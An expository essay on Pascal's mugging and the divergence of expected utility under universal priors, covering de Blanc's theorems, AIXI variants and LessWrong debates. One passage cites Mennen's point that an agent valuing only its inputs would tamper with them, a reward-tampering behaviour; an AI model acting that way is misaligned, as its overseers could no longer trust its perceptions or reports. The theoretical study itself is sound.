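# Pascal's Mugging and the Divergence of Expected Utility: One Problem or Two?

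## The mugger's offer, expected utility and the universal prior

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. A stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, favours handing over one's money, even though the stranger is almost certainly lying. Another problem for the theory is the divergence (or non-convergence) of expected utility. For certain agents, the sum that should rank their options has no finite total, so the options can't be ranked. The question is whether these problems have the same cause, even though the theory gives an absurd answer in one and no answer in the other.

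### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, whatever the weather. Walking without it is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it. If taking the umbrella is instead worth 4, and leaving it is worth 2 in the rain and 8 in the dry, the ranking of the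 outcomes is the same. But leaving it now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The advice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

So a large utility can make up for a small probability. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give an everyday example in which someone who measures utility in dollars should prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $10. By the same arithmetic, that person should also give up the $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of $100 million, which has an expected value of $100.

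How far this can go depends on whether the utility function is bounded, meaning that the utilities of all outcomes lie between two fixed finite numbers. Someone who values each extra happy day as much as the one before has an unbounded function, because n days are worth n. If n days were worth n/(n + 1) instead, the first day would be worth a half and any number of later days would add less than another half, so the function would be bounded. Diminishing returns alone do not produce a bound. The logarithm of a fortune grows more and more slowly as the fortune increases, but it still exceeds any given number once the fortune is large enough.

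The difference matters most for remote possibilities. If no outcome is worth more than a million units, an outcome with a probability of one in a quadrillion can add at most a billionth of a unit to the total. If there is no limit, then for any probability above zero, some finite outcome is good enough (or bad enough, if the function has no limit on the downside) to outweigh everything else in the sum.

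### Program length as a measure of plausibility

Calculating expected utility also requires probabilities, even for claims nobody has tested. A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set priors that favours simpler hypotheses.

Simplicity here means program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with toy programs. Two short lines of code print zeros for ever. Printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes a longer program, because it has to count the zeros. A million random digits usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves.

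Solomonoff's prior turns these lengths into probabilities. If a coin flip decides each bit of a program, a particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024, and a particular twenty-bit program with probability 2^-20, about 1 in a million. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines the prior probability of a string as the probability that a program chosen this way produces output beginning with that string, which is the sum of 2^-length over all programs that do so. The shortest programs contribute most, so as a rule of thumb, a hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long has a prior of about 2^-n.

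A universal prior is any prior that gives every computable hypothesis (every hypothesis that some program can spell out) a positive probability, with more for shorter programs. The reason to include every hypothesis is that, by the rules of probability, one that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an agent that begins by spreading its belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. The hypothesis that all ravens are black then starts at exactly zero, and a million black ravens in a row will not raise it. A universal prior avoids this by giving every hypothesis on an infinite list a positive probability, which is possible because a series such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. But the list also includes very strange hypotheses, so an agent with this prior cannot dismiss a mugger's story by setting its probability to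 zero.

Solomonoff's prior has two well-known defects. No program can compute it exactly, and its values depend on the choice of programming language. Neth argues that the usual replies to these defects undermine each other. These defects matter little for the mugging, because changing the language changes each prior probability by at most a fixed factor, and the mugger can name numbers large enough to outweigh any fixed factor.

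The prior is used mainly in the theory of ideal agents. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner, maximises its expected rewards under an interactive version of Solomonoff's prior. In the standard model there are finitely many possible rewards, and later ones are discounted so that the total cannot exceed a fixed limit. AIXI's utility is therefore bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the model to a wider class of utility functions, partly because a designer may want an AI to pursue something other than a reward signal. Someone must then decide whether to allow unbounded utility functions.

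### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. He starts from the fact that a program's length does not reflect how long it runs or how much memory it uses. A very short program can therefore describe something very large.

To show how large, Yudkowsky uses a notation due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with carets standing in for Knuth's upward arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation:

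3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987.

This is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of three threes gives the 7.6 trillion just computed, and a tower of four is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The observable universe has far too few atoms to write out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits, yet a program of a few lines specifies it completely. With a fourth arrow, 3^^^^3 means 3^^^(3^^^3), and the program is hardly longer.

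In the story, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. For this to be true, our world would have to be a computer simulation, the stranger would have to be in touch with whoever runs it, and the outside world would need enough computing power for the massacre. Describing all of that takes a long program, so its prior probability is tiny. If the program needs a million bits, the probability is 2^-1,000,000, which has about 301,000 zeros after the decimal point. Multiplying the four-storey tower 3^3^3^3 by this probability removes only about 301,000 of its 3.6 trillion digits. 3^^^^3 loses about the same number of digits, a negligible fraction of its total. If each life counts for as much as the last, the expected loss from refusing is still so large that maximizing expected utility favours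 handing over the five dollars.

Yudkowsky claims that utility can grow much faster than prior probability shrinks. If one more arrow makes the program ten bits longer, the prior falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims rises from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3.

The title refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile at any positive probability. The familiar reply is that other possible gods might reward disbelief, and that infinite rewards on opposite sides cancel because they are all the same size. Finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. The mugging depends on the difference between the probability that the victims die if one refuses and the probability that they die if one pays, and almost any difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, dominates the decision. Readers of the post argued over whether such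 a difference exists. One objected that paying is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that what we know about people applies to a being from outside the simulation. That doubt is fair, but even the slightest tendency to keep promises would be enough for the mugger's argument.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that one should pay, but he could not say which principle the calculation violates. An AI built to calculate these probabilities would have no reason to dismiss the stranger the way a person does.

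### The price Pascal names

In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun and so has to bargain. This Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. He puts no limit on utility, values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and counts later days as much as earlier ones. The story uses no universal prior and no infinite rewards, and the mugger insists on having only finite powers.

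Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is far less credible than a promise of 100. He can keep refusing as long as the odds drop with each increase in the offer. So the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that this is true and that the mugger will keep any promise made that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16.

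The rest is multiplication. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion days at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion has an expected value of one day, so Pascal would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10^18 days × 10^-16 = 100 days.

Subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth leaves an expected surplus of 99 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the calculation and pays. More generally, if the price is c and the victim has committed to a probability p, every promise greater than c/p is worth buying.

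The outcome depends largely on whether Pascal gives his odds before or after he hears the reward. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who will not give odds first. He reasons that in a contest to name the higher number, the second player always wins. When pressed, he offers a formula instead of a single probability. The chance of receiving x promised days is 1/(1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)). A promise of 10^18 days then has a probability of about 10^-24 and an expected value of about a millionth of a day. Larger promises have about the same expected value, because the probability falls about as fast as the reward grows, so a mugger who makes a single promise of this kind does not get the wallet.

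An agent is open to mugging if some finite promise, however implausible, is worth more to it than the price asked. Bostrom's Pascal is open to mugging because his answer about "any promise" sets a minimum probability that the mugger will deliver, whatever the reward. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal sets no such minimum. An agent with unbounded utility and a universal prior has no minimum either, since longer programs get smaller probabilities, but its probabilities do not fall in proportion to the reward. They depend on the length of the description, and 3^^^3 has a much shorter description than most numbers with a hundred thousand digits. If such an agent values each additional life or day equally, Yudkowsky's mugger can mug it without first asking for its odds.

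### A sum with no total

In all these bargains the victim weighs one enormous but finite reward, and the arithmetic gives a definite result, such as 99 days. Divergence arises when an act has infinitely many possible outcomes. The standard illustration is the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in a letter of 1713. It is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738.

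In the St. Petersburg game someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on, and the expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + (1/16 × 16) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The running total is 10 after ten terms and 1,000 after a thousand, and it grows without limit even though every term is finite. Every prize is finite too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses. Any entry fee is therefore worth paying under the rule of maximising expected value. Yet three players in four will win no more than $4, and only about one in 500 will win $1,024 or more.

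Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that people value money for the use they can make of it. One of his proposals was that utility grows as the square root of the sum won. The terms then shrink (0.71, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 and so on) and add up to about 2.4, the utility of a little under $6. This makes the total finite for the original game, but not if the house raises the prizes enough. If it pays 4^n dollars, the square roots are 2^n and the terms are all 1 again. Modern versions set the prizes at 2^n units of utility. Cramér's other proposal was to cap utility, because he thought nobody could enjoy more than 10 or 20 million coins. A cap keeps the total finite however large the prizes are. In the original game, if no prize is worth more than 2^24, about 16.8 million, the first 24 terms add up to 24 and the rest to 1, for a total of 25.

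An expected value that doesn't converge causes more trouble than an exaggerated price would. In a variant that Mark Colyvan calls the Petrograd game, the player wins a dollar more than in the St. Petersburg game on every possible sequence of flips. It is plainly the better game, but neither game has a finite expected value, so comparing expected values cannot show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hájek and Smithson with the observation that any act with a positive probability, however small, of leading to a St. Petersburg game also has an infinite expectation. If losses can grow as well as gains, adding the same terms in different orders may give different totals, which also counts as non-convergence.

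Expected utility can diverge even when nobody offers the agent a St. Petersburg game. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, under a universal prior, an unbounded computable utility function gives no finite expected utility to any act the agent has not already tried. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the mugging with de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006, so the mugging and the non-convergence problem at least developed together. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result from single acts to whole policies, and concluded that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility depends only on what it perceives.

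## Why expected utility diverges under a universal prior

### The argument from program length

An agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function faces something like a St. Petersburg game whatever it does. A single family of programs is enough to show this. For each whole number n, there is a program that goes through the possible universes in a fixed order, computes the utility of each, and outputs the first one with utility above n^2. The program can calculate these utilities because the utility function is computable, and the search always ends because the function has no upper limit.

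These programs are identical except for the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and the rest of the program takes a fixed number of bits, c. The prior probability is therefore about 2^-(log n + c), which equals 2^-c/n. The program's term in the expected utility sum is at least

n^2 × 2^-c/n = 2^-c × n.

The terms grow with n, so the sum has no finite total.

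The overhead c only delays the growth. Suppose the search instructions take 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text.

| n | Utility, at least | Prior probability | Term in the sum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 2^20 | 2^-1010 | 2^-990 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2^40 | 2^-1020 | 2^-980 |
| 2^1000 | 2^2000 | 2^-2000 | 1 |
| 2^2000 | 2^4000 | 2^-3000 | 2^1000 |

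The early terms are negligible, but once n passes 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, every term is greater than 1. A program also needs extra bits to mark where n ends. It can first state how many digits n has, which takes about 20 bits for a number with 1,000 binary digits. The terms then reach 1 slightly later but still grow without limit. Diminishing returns that leave utility unbounded don't prevent the divergence either, because the program can search until it finds a universe with high enough utility.

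A universe must also fit what the agent has already seen. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished online note, handles this by writing every past observation into the program, which adds a huge but fixed number of bits, C. The program then creates m^^^m copies of a long happy life. The program's probability is about (2^-C)/m, and the number of lives is 1 for m = 1, 4 for m = 2, and 3^^^3 for m = 3. Even if the observations fill a gigabyte, so that C is about 8 billion, the third term is already enormous, because dividing 3^^^3 by 2^C hardly changes it.

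That version assumes that each extra happy life counts as much as the last. For other utility functions, the program has to search for a universe with high utility. According to the note, a program that judges universes by simulating them may create happiness and suffering along the way, which would also count towards the total. To avoid this, the program would need a safe way to prove that a universe has high utility without running it.

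A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests building a St. Petersburg game out of the utility function itself. One way is to use a program that reads coin flips until the first head, on flip n, and then produces an outcome worth at least 2^n. If the program is c bits long without the flips, that outcome has a prior probability of at least 2^-c × 2^-n. It therefore contributes a term of at least 2^-c to the expected utility sum, and there is one such term for every n. The agent thus gives a small positive probability to already being in a St. Petersburg game, and Hájek and Smithson observed that any such probability makes the expectation infinite.

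### De Blanc's theorem

The n^2 argument needs a prior that falls no faster than 2^-length, and some priors fall much faster. In an example from de Blanc's 2009 paper, the i-th program in a numbered list has weight 2^-i. Program 1,000 then gets 2^-1000, whereas its length of about 10 bits would have given it about 1 in 1,000. The program for n in the family above is at about place 2^c × n in the list, so under this prior its term goes to zero as n grows. Programs that look for a utility above 2^(n^2) would restore the divergence, but an even steeper prior would remove it again.

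The 2007 theorem covers all these priors. In de Blanc's setting, the environment is a function h from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input k, receives h(k), and values the result at U(h(k)). It has tested finitely many inputs and knows their results.

The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those results. Suppose it has tried 1, 2 and 3 and received 2, 4 and 6. The rule "double the input" fits, and so does the function that doubles 1, 2 and 3 and returns 3^^^3 for every other input.

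The theorem has two main conditions. First, the prior must give each of these functions a positive probability, and some program must be able to compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the function's number in the list. The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable. Solomonoff's are not, but 2^-length is a computable lower bound on them. Second, the utility function must be at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function V. Every unbounded computable utility function meets this condition, since it can serve as its own V, and so do some uncomputable ones.

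The expected utility of an input k is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of the probability of f times U(f(k)). Under these conditions, the sum does not converge for any untested k.

### The proof

De Blanc starts with a function, B, that grows faster than any computable function. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs each on the input k. B(x) is the largest output from programs 0 to x, ignoring those that never halt. If program 0 outputs 7, program 1 runs for ever, program 2 outputs 2 and program 3 outputs 40, then B(0), B(1) and B(2) are all 7 and B(3) is 40. B is closely related to the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

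The key lemma is that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function f only finitely often. The excess would then have a largest value, and adding that value plus 1 to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that some program looks up its own number, p, and outputs F(p) whatever the input. Program p is one of the programs from 0 to p, so B(p) must be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

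De Blanc next turns large outputs into large utilities by building a hypothesis about the environment from each program n. The hypothesis returns the known results on tested inputs. On any other input, it runs program n on k and returns the first number y for which |V(y)| is at least program n's output. If program n outputs 40, the hypothesis predicts a result worth at least 40 or at most −40. The search for y always ends because V is unbounded.

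De Blanc's claim that every function built this way is one of the agent's hypotheses is false if program n never halts on k, because the function then has no value there. The error doesn't affect the proof, which only needs the programs that produce the values of B, and those programs halt.

The next step is to compare the utilities with the probabilities. A program can build the hypothesis from program n mechanically, so it can also compute the lower bound on that hypothesis's probability. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by this bound, rounded up, among the hypotheses built from programs 0 to x. Bounds of zero are left out, and they can occur only for programs that never halt. Then q is a computable function.

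For any j, one of the programs from 0 to j outputs B(j). The hypothesis built from it has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(j). By the lemma, B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j, and for each of those

probability × |utility| ≥ B(j)/q(j) > 1.

B grows without limit, so these values of j supply infinitely many different hypotheses.

A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, but infinitely many terms here are larger than 1 in absolute value. Rearranging them doesn't help, because every order includes all of them. The total is infinite if all the utilities are positive, and may not exist if some are positive and some negative. A bounded utility function always gives a finite sum, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

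### An attempted counterexample

By the end of May 2011, LessWrong readers were discussing a post called *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*. The post uses the unbounded utility function U(n) = n and hypotheses f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on. Hypothesis f_i has probability 3/4^i and never predicts more than 2^i for any input. The probabilities add up to 1. The terms of the expected utility are at most 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which add up to 3. The expected utility therefore seems to be finite even though the utility function is unbounded.

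The post's arithmetic is correct, but its author chose the set of hypotheses, and the theorem requires that set to contain every computable function that fits the agent's data. The author at first insisted that a counterexample may use any case. A commenter then described a function that equals f_4 on every tested input and −k on every other input k. This function is computable and fits the data as well as f_4 does, so any set that contains f_4 must also contain it. The author's list omitted it, and the author conceded.

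A universal prior can give every computable function a positive probability, because the computable functions fit in a single list. The author also suspected that there were too many functions for this, which would be true if the prior had to include all functions from numbers to numbers.

Another commenter thought it easy to "oversell" the theorem, because it depends on the lower bound. A program must supply that bound for every candidate in the list, even candidates that never halt and so aren't hypotheses. Someone in the same discussion suggested dividing the probability of each hypothesis by the utility it predicts. If the weight of hypothesis n is 2^-n divided by its predicted utility, its term is 2^-n and the sum is finite. The theorem doesn't apply to these weights, because no program can compute a positive lower bound for all of them. To find the predicted utilities, it would have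 to run programs that may never halt.

So the condition excludes some priors that would avoid divergence, namely those that give a hypothesis a lower probability because it predicts a very good or very bad result. That seems reasonable if a prior is meant to measure plausibility alone. Program length depends only on the hypothesis, but if probabilities also depended on utilities, two agents with the same evidence could disagree about the facts merely because they wanted different things.

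### An agent that acts over time

In the 2007 setting, the agent makes one choice and receives one result. AIXI acts repeatedly, so it has to compare policies, which specify what to do after every possible history. De Blanc's 2009 paper covers this case. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns a perception, which may depend on all the actions so far. The utility function assigns a value to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

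The theorem requires the utility function to be unbounded in a way that a program can detect. For some sequences, the program must be able to compute, from a finite beginning, a lower bound on utility that holds however the sequence continues, and these lower bounds must have no upper limit. De Blanc shows that the expected utility of any policy is then either undefined or +∞. If the same condition holds for losses, expected utility is either undefined or −∞, and if it holds for both, expected utility is undefined. An infinite value is no more useful for choosing between policies than an undefined one, because when utility is unbounded above and bounded below, all policies tie at +∞.

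The proof uses environments whose output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Each one reproduces the perceptions so far, continues with a string that guarantees a utility of at least B(j), and then repeats a single symbol forever. Every policy's sum therefore contains the same infinitely many terms of at least 1. Comparing policies by the difference between their sums doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument extends to differences. More experience doesn't help either. These environments assign probability 1 to everything the agent has seen, so by Bayes' rule the evidence can't make them less probable.

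In the discussion of *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, one participant read the 2009 result as a possible argument for discounting the future. Discounting alone does not prevent divergence, because the 2007 theorem involves no passage of time, and a single perception can be worth any amount if the utility function is unbounded.

### Four ways out

At the end of the 2009 paper, de Blanc lists four assumptions that one could give up. The simplest change may be to use a bounded utility function. Another is to consider fewer hypotheses. In the failed counterexample, for instance, the sum is finite for an agent that considers only the hypotheses on the list. But one commenter pointed out that the agent would have to give zero probability to hypotheses that nothing has ruled out, such as that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. That hypothesis seems implausible,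 but no evidence could then raise its probability above zero, even if the laws did fail on that day.

A third possibility is a utility function that does not depend only on perceptions. De Blanc admits that the restriction to perceptions may be the paper's most questionable assumption, since people care about their family and friends, not just their perceptions of them. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, drops the restriction because an agent that values only its inputs will tamper with them if it can. Mennen instead lets utility depend on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions. This puts the agent outside the 2009 theorem but does not guarantee a finite sum. Mennen notes that the sum might not converge if utility is unbounded, and assumes a bound. The argument from program length is another reason to doubt that dropping the restriction is enough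 for convergence, because its programs pick out whole universes rather than sequences of perceptions.

The fourth possibility is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility function is unbounded because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length. De Blanc states that every policy still has a finite expected utility.

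For a computable policy and the steep prior from the 2009 paper, the terms have a finite sum. The program at place i in the list is about log i bits long, and its output can't be much more complex than the program. The terms are therefore roughly 2^-i × log i, plus a constant times 2^-i.

With the standard prior, based on 2^-length, the sum is infinite. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves this for finite strings. The sum of K(s) × 2^-K(s) over all strings diverges, where K(s) is the complexity of the string s. The proof relies on a universal prior dominating every distribution that a program can approximate from below, meaning that it gives each string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other distribution gives it. If the sum were finite, multiplying the prior of each long string by its complexity and rescaling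 would produce another distribution of this kind. But the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones would have no upper limit, so the universal prior would not dominate the new distribution, which is a contradiction.

The result also holds for infinite sequences, because an environment can output a string, mark its end, and then repeat one symbol forever. Tadaki's theorem also covers functions that grow more slowly than complexity, such as the logarithm of complexity. So expected utility can also diverge for an uncomputable utility function, even one that grows very slowly.

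Some unbounded functions do have a finite expectation under the standard prior. Suppose all the outcomes are put in a list, and we mark the point after which the remaining outcomes have a total probability below 1/2, then the point after which they have a total below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. If utility starts at zero and rises by 1 at each of these points, it has no limit, but its expectation is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. No program can find all these points, since the function would then be computable and the sum would have to diverge. It is also hard to see why anyone's preferences would follow such a function.

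### Continuous utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter faced the same problem when they extended AIXI to general utility functions in 2025. Wyeth introduced the paper in a note, *AIXI with general utility functions*, which describes it as apparently the first general and rigorous treatment of the subject. The new agent can assign a utility to any history of actions and perceptions, including one that stops after finitely many steps. But the utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that as an infinite history unfolds, the range of utilities still possible must shrink to a single value.

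They impose this condition so that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, while never pressing is worth 0. It is always better to wait one more step before pressing, so the agent has no best policy even though its utility is bounded by 1. Mennen used almost the same example in 2012. The utility function is not continuous, because an agent that never presses could still have obtained nearly 1 at every step but ends up with 0.

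Continuity, however, guarantees a bound, because AIXI has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Suppose that utility had no upper limit. Then at least one of the possible first steps would leave unlimited utility still possible, as would at least one of the steps that could follow it, and so on. Taking such a step every time produces an infinite history along which the range of possible utilities remains unlimited, which contradicts continuity.

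Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes, for example, an agent whose utility is the number of heads it sees before the first tail, or 0 if the heads never end. Every history has a finite utility, but there is no upper limit, and after n heads the final count could still be n or any larger number. De Blanc's 2009 theorem applies to this agent because the count is known once the first tail appears. Wyeth and Hutter's result is compatible with de Blanc's because they keep the universal prior but their continuity condition makes every permitted utility function bounded.

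The paper also changes how AIXI handles hypotheses that stop making predictions. The programs behind AIXI's prior may stop producing output, and no procedure can exclude all those that do, so the probabilities of the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, and they study the Choquet integral, a rule that assumes the worst about the missing part. For a utility function that is never negative, the rule adds up the probabilities of reaching each level of utility. This would not stop expected utility from diverging for an unbounded function, because the pessimism affects only the missing probability. The program that builds a St. Petersburg game almost never stops producing output, so its prizes keep their full weight in the sum.

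## The case that they are one problem

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, one reader wrote that expected utility does not converge for most sensible unbounded utility functions under Solomonoff's prior, and linked to de Blanc's 2007 paper. Another agreed that this was important but said it "doesn't feel like the same problem as the mugging", and asked whether it might be the same problem in disguise.

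The reply was a story about two muggers. The first offers 3^^^3 units of utility for $5. An agent that takes tiny probabilities of huge utilities seriously must consider the chance of talking this mugger into a better offer, and the chance that a second mugger around the corner will offer 4^^^4 units for the agent's last $5. The agent can't accept the second offer if it has already paid the first mugger. Since 4^^^4 is vastly larger than 3^^^3, the second mugger can matter more even if that meeting is far less likely. The commenter said this "explosion" of possibilities is basically what de Blanc's paper describes. Someone else in the thread similarly worried that a person who gives in to every mugger may have no money left when a truthful one comes along.

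A story with two muggers has only a few outcomes, so its expected utility is finite. It shows that a larger possibility can overturn the verdict, but not that ever larger possibilities would keep overturning it. The story alone is therefore not enough to show that Pascal's Mugging and the divergence of expected utility are one problem.

### Utility that outgrows improbability

Both problems arise because a hypothesis can involve far more utility without being much less probable. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky presents this as a general fact about programs. This leads him to ask, without mentioning a mugger, how a mind that prefers simple explanations can avoid basing its decisions on tiny probabilities of vast utilities.

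De Blanc's proof uses a stronger version of the same fact. A prior could fall steeply enough to offset numbers like 3^^^^3, because a program can compute them, but no prior that meets de Blanc's conditions can fall fast enough to offset the growth of the Busy Beaver function.

Pentashagon (2013) adds the Busy Beaver function to the mugger's offer in *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging*. For $5, the victim may pick one deal from a set. In deal N, the mugger promises to run an N-bit program on a computer with no limits. If the program halts, the victim gains one unit of utility for every bit it wrote. If it never halts, the victim loses the $5. Let BB(N) be the longest output of any N-bit program that halts. If the bits are random, the chance of getting a program with that output is at least 2^-N.

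A commenter objected that a positive expected gain may still be worth less than $5, and Pentashagon conceded the point. But de Blanc's lemma fills the gap. If r is the chance that the mugger keeps the bargain, the expected gain from deal N is at least

r × 2^-N × BB(N).

A program can compute (1,000,000/r) × 2^N, so BB(N) is greater than this for infinitely many N. Some deals are therefore worth more than a million units, others more than a billion, and so on. The same is true if r falls as N grows, as long as a program can compute how fast it falls. The victim has every reason to accept the offer but cannot choose a deal, because there is always a better one.

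The two problems also share some history. Yudkowsky published his post on 19 October 2007, after the 2006 discussion with de Blanc, Nick Hay and Marcello Herreshoff. De Blanc's proof followed in December. This is weak evidence that the problems are the same, since people can discuss one problem and then work on another. Neither of de Blanc's papers mentions the mugging.

### A mugging without a mugger

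A LessWrong commenter called Kindly doubted that the mugger adds much to the problem. Readers of the thread under *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* could already assign a probability to Kindly torturing a vast number of simulated people. Kindly asked whether a few words on the subject would really change that probability. If not, and you are vulnerable to the mugging, you can, in Kindly's words, "mug yourself just fine without my help".

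Another commenter replied that even a minute change would be enough. A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros. If the mugger's words shift the probability by one in a googolplex, the shift multiplied by 3^^^3 is still large enough to determine the decision. Under Solomonoff's prior, it is hard to see how the shift could be that small, because the mugger's story takes far less than a googol bytes to describe. Kindly answered that such a shift determines the decision only if the reasons for and against handing over $5 were already balanced to within one part in a googolplex. If they were not, some other remote hypothesis was already determining the decision before the mugger spoke.

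The other commenter then understood the point and gave an example. The existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for a god who will torture people for eternity if they steal from the cookie jar. An AI that follows expected utility would probably not destroy all cookie jars, because there is no reason to think this particular hypothesis would outweigh all the rest, but some hypothesis would. The commenter suggested that the mugger distracts people from this problem because humans evolved to resist cheats and the story triggers that resistance, but the problem remains when nobody is trying to cheat.

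One defense of including the mugger in the story is that it turns the puzzle into a definite decision, which people can discuss without first agreeing on a prior or a moral theory. That makes the mugger useful for explaining the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem arises only when there is a mugger.

In a comment on Pentashagon's post, Kindly called the version without a mugger the scariest. Kindly argued that even before reading the comment, a reader could have thought of the hypothesis that sending Kindly $5 by PayPal would save 3^^^3 people from torture and get them candy instead. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the real core of Pascal's Mugging" and that he was somewhat surprised Bostrom had left it out.

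His explanation was close to de Blanc's proof. Suppose an agent values all people equally, however many there are, and favours simple hypotheses. The size of the world a hypothesis describes can grow as fast as the Busy Beaver function of the hypothesis's complexity, so tiny differences between the probabilities of very unlikely hypotheses dominate every decision. For this to happen, the agent only needs to give some probability to the mugger having an ordinary computer of any size, not one with impossible powers.

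If Yudkowsky is right about the core of his own thought experiment, the mugging arises from the agent's prior and utility function, which also cause expected utility to diverge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* says that an agent whose expected utilities diverge is "subject to chronic Pascal's mugging". A policy of refusing all threats might discourage muggers, but another commenter, Paul Crowley, noted that the version without a mugger rules out solutions of this kind.

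The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo illustrated the idea with a chart in 2018. Each star on the chart represents a possible outcome of an act, with less probable outcomes farther right and better ones higher up. For an agent with unbounded utility, the stars spread farther above and below the middle toward the right. Kokotajlo calls this a funnel-shaped action profile.

One of his examples is a gift of $7,000 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The likelier outcomes give an expected value of about one life saved. In a far less likely outcome, a net saves a visitor from another dimension who goes on to save 10^10^10^10 people. In another, the visitor kills that many. The values of these outcomes are so extreme that they far outweigh the one life, even after being multiplied by their tiny probabilities. As one adds more such outcomes, the running total of expected value swings between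 enormous gains and enormous losses, even though this is an ordinary donation with no mugger involved.

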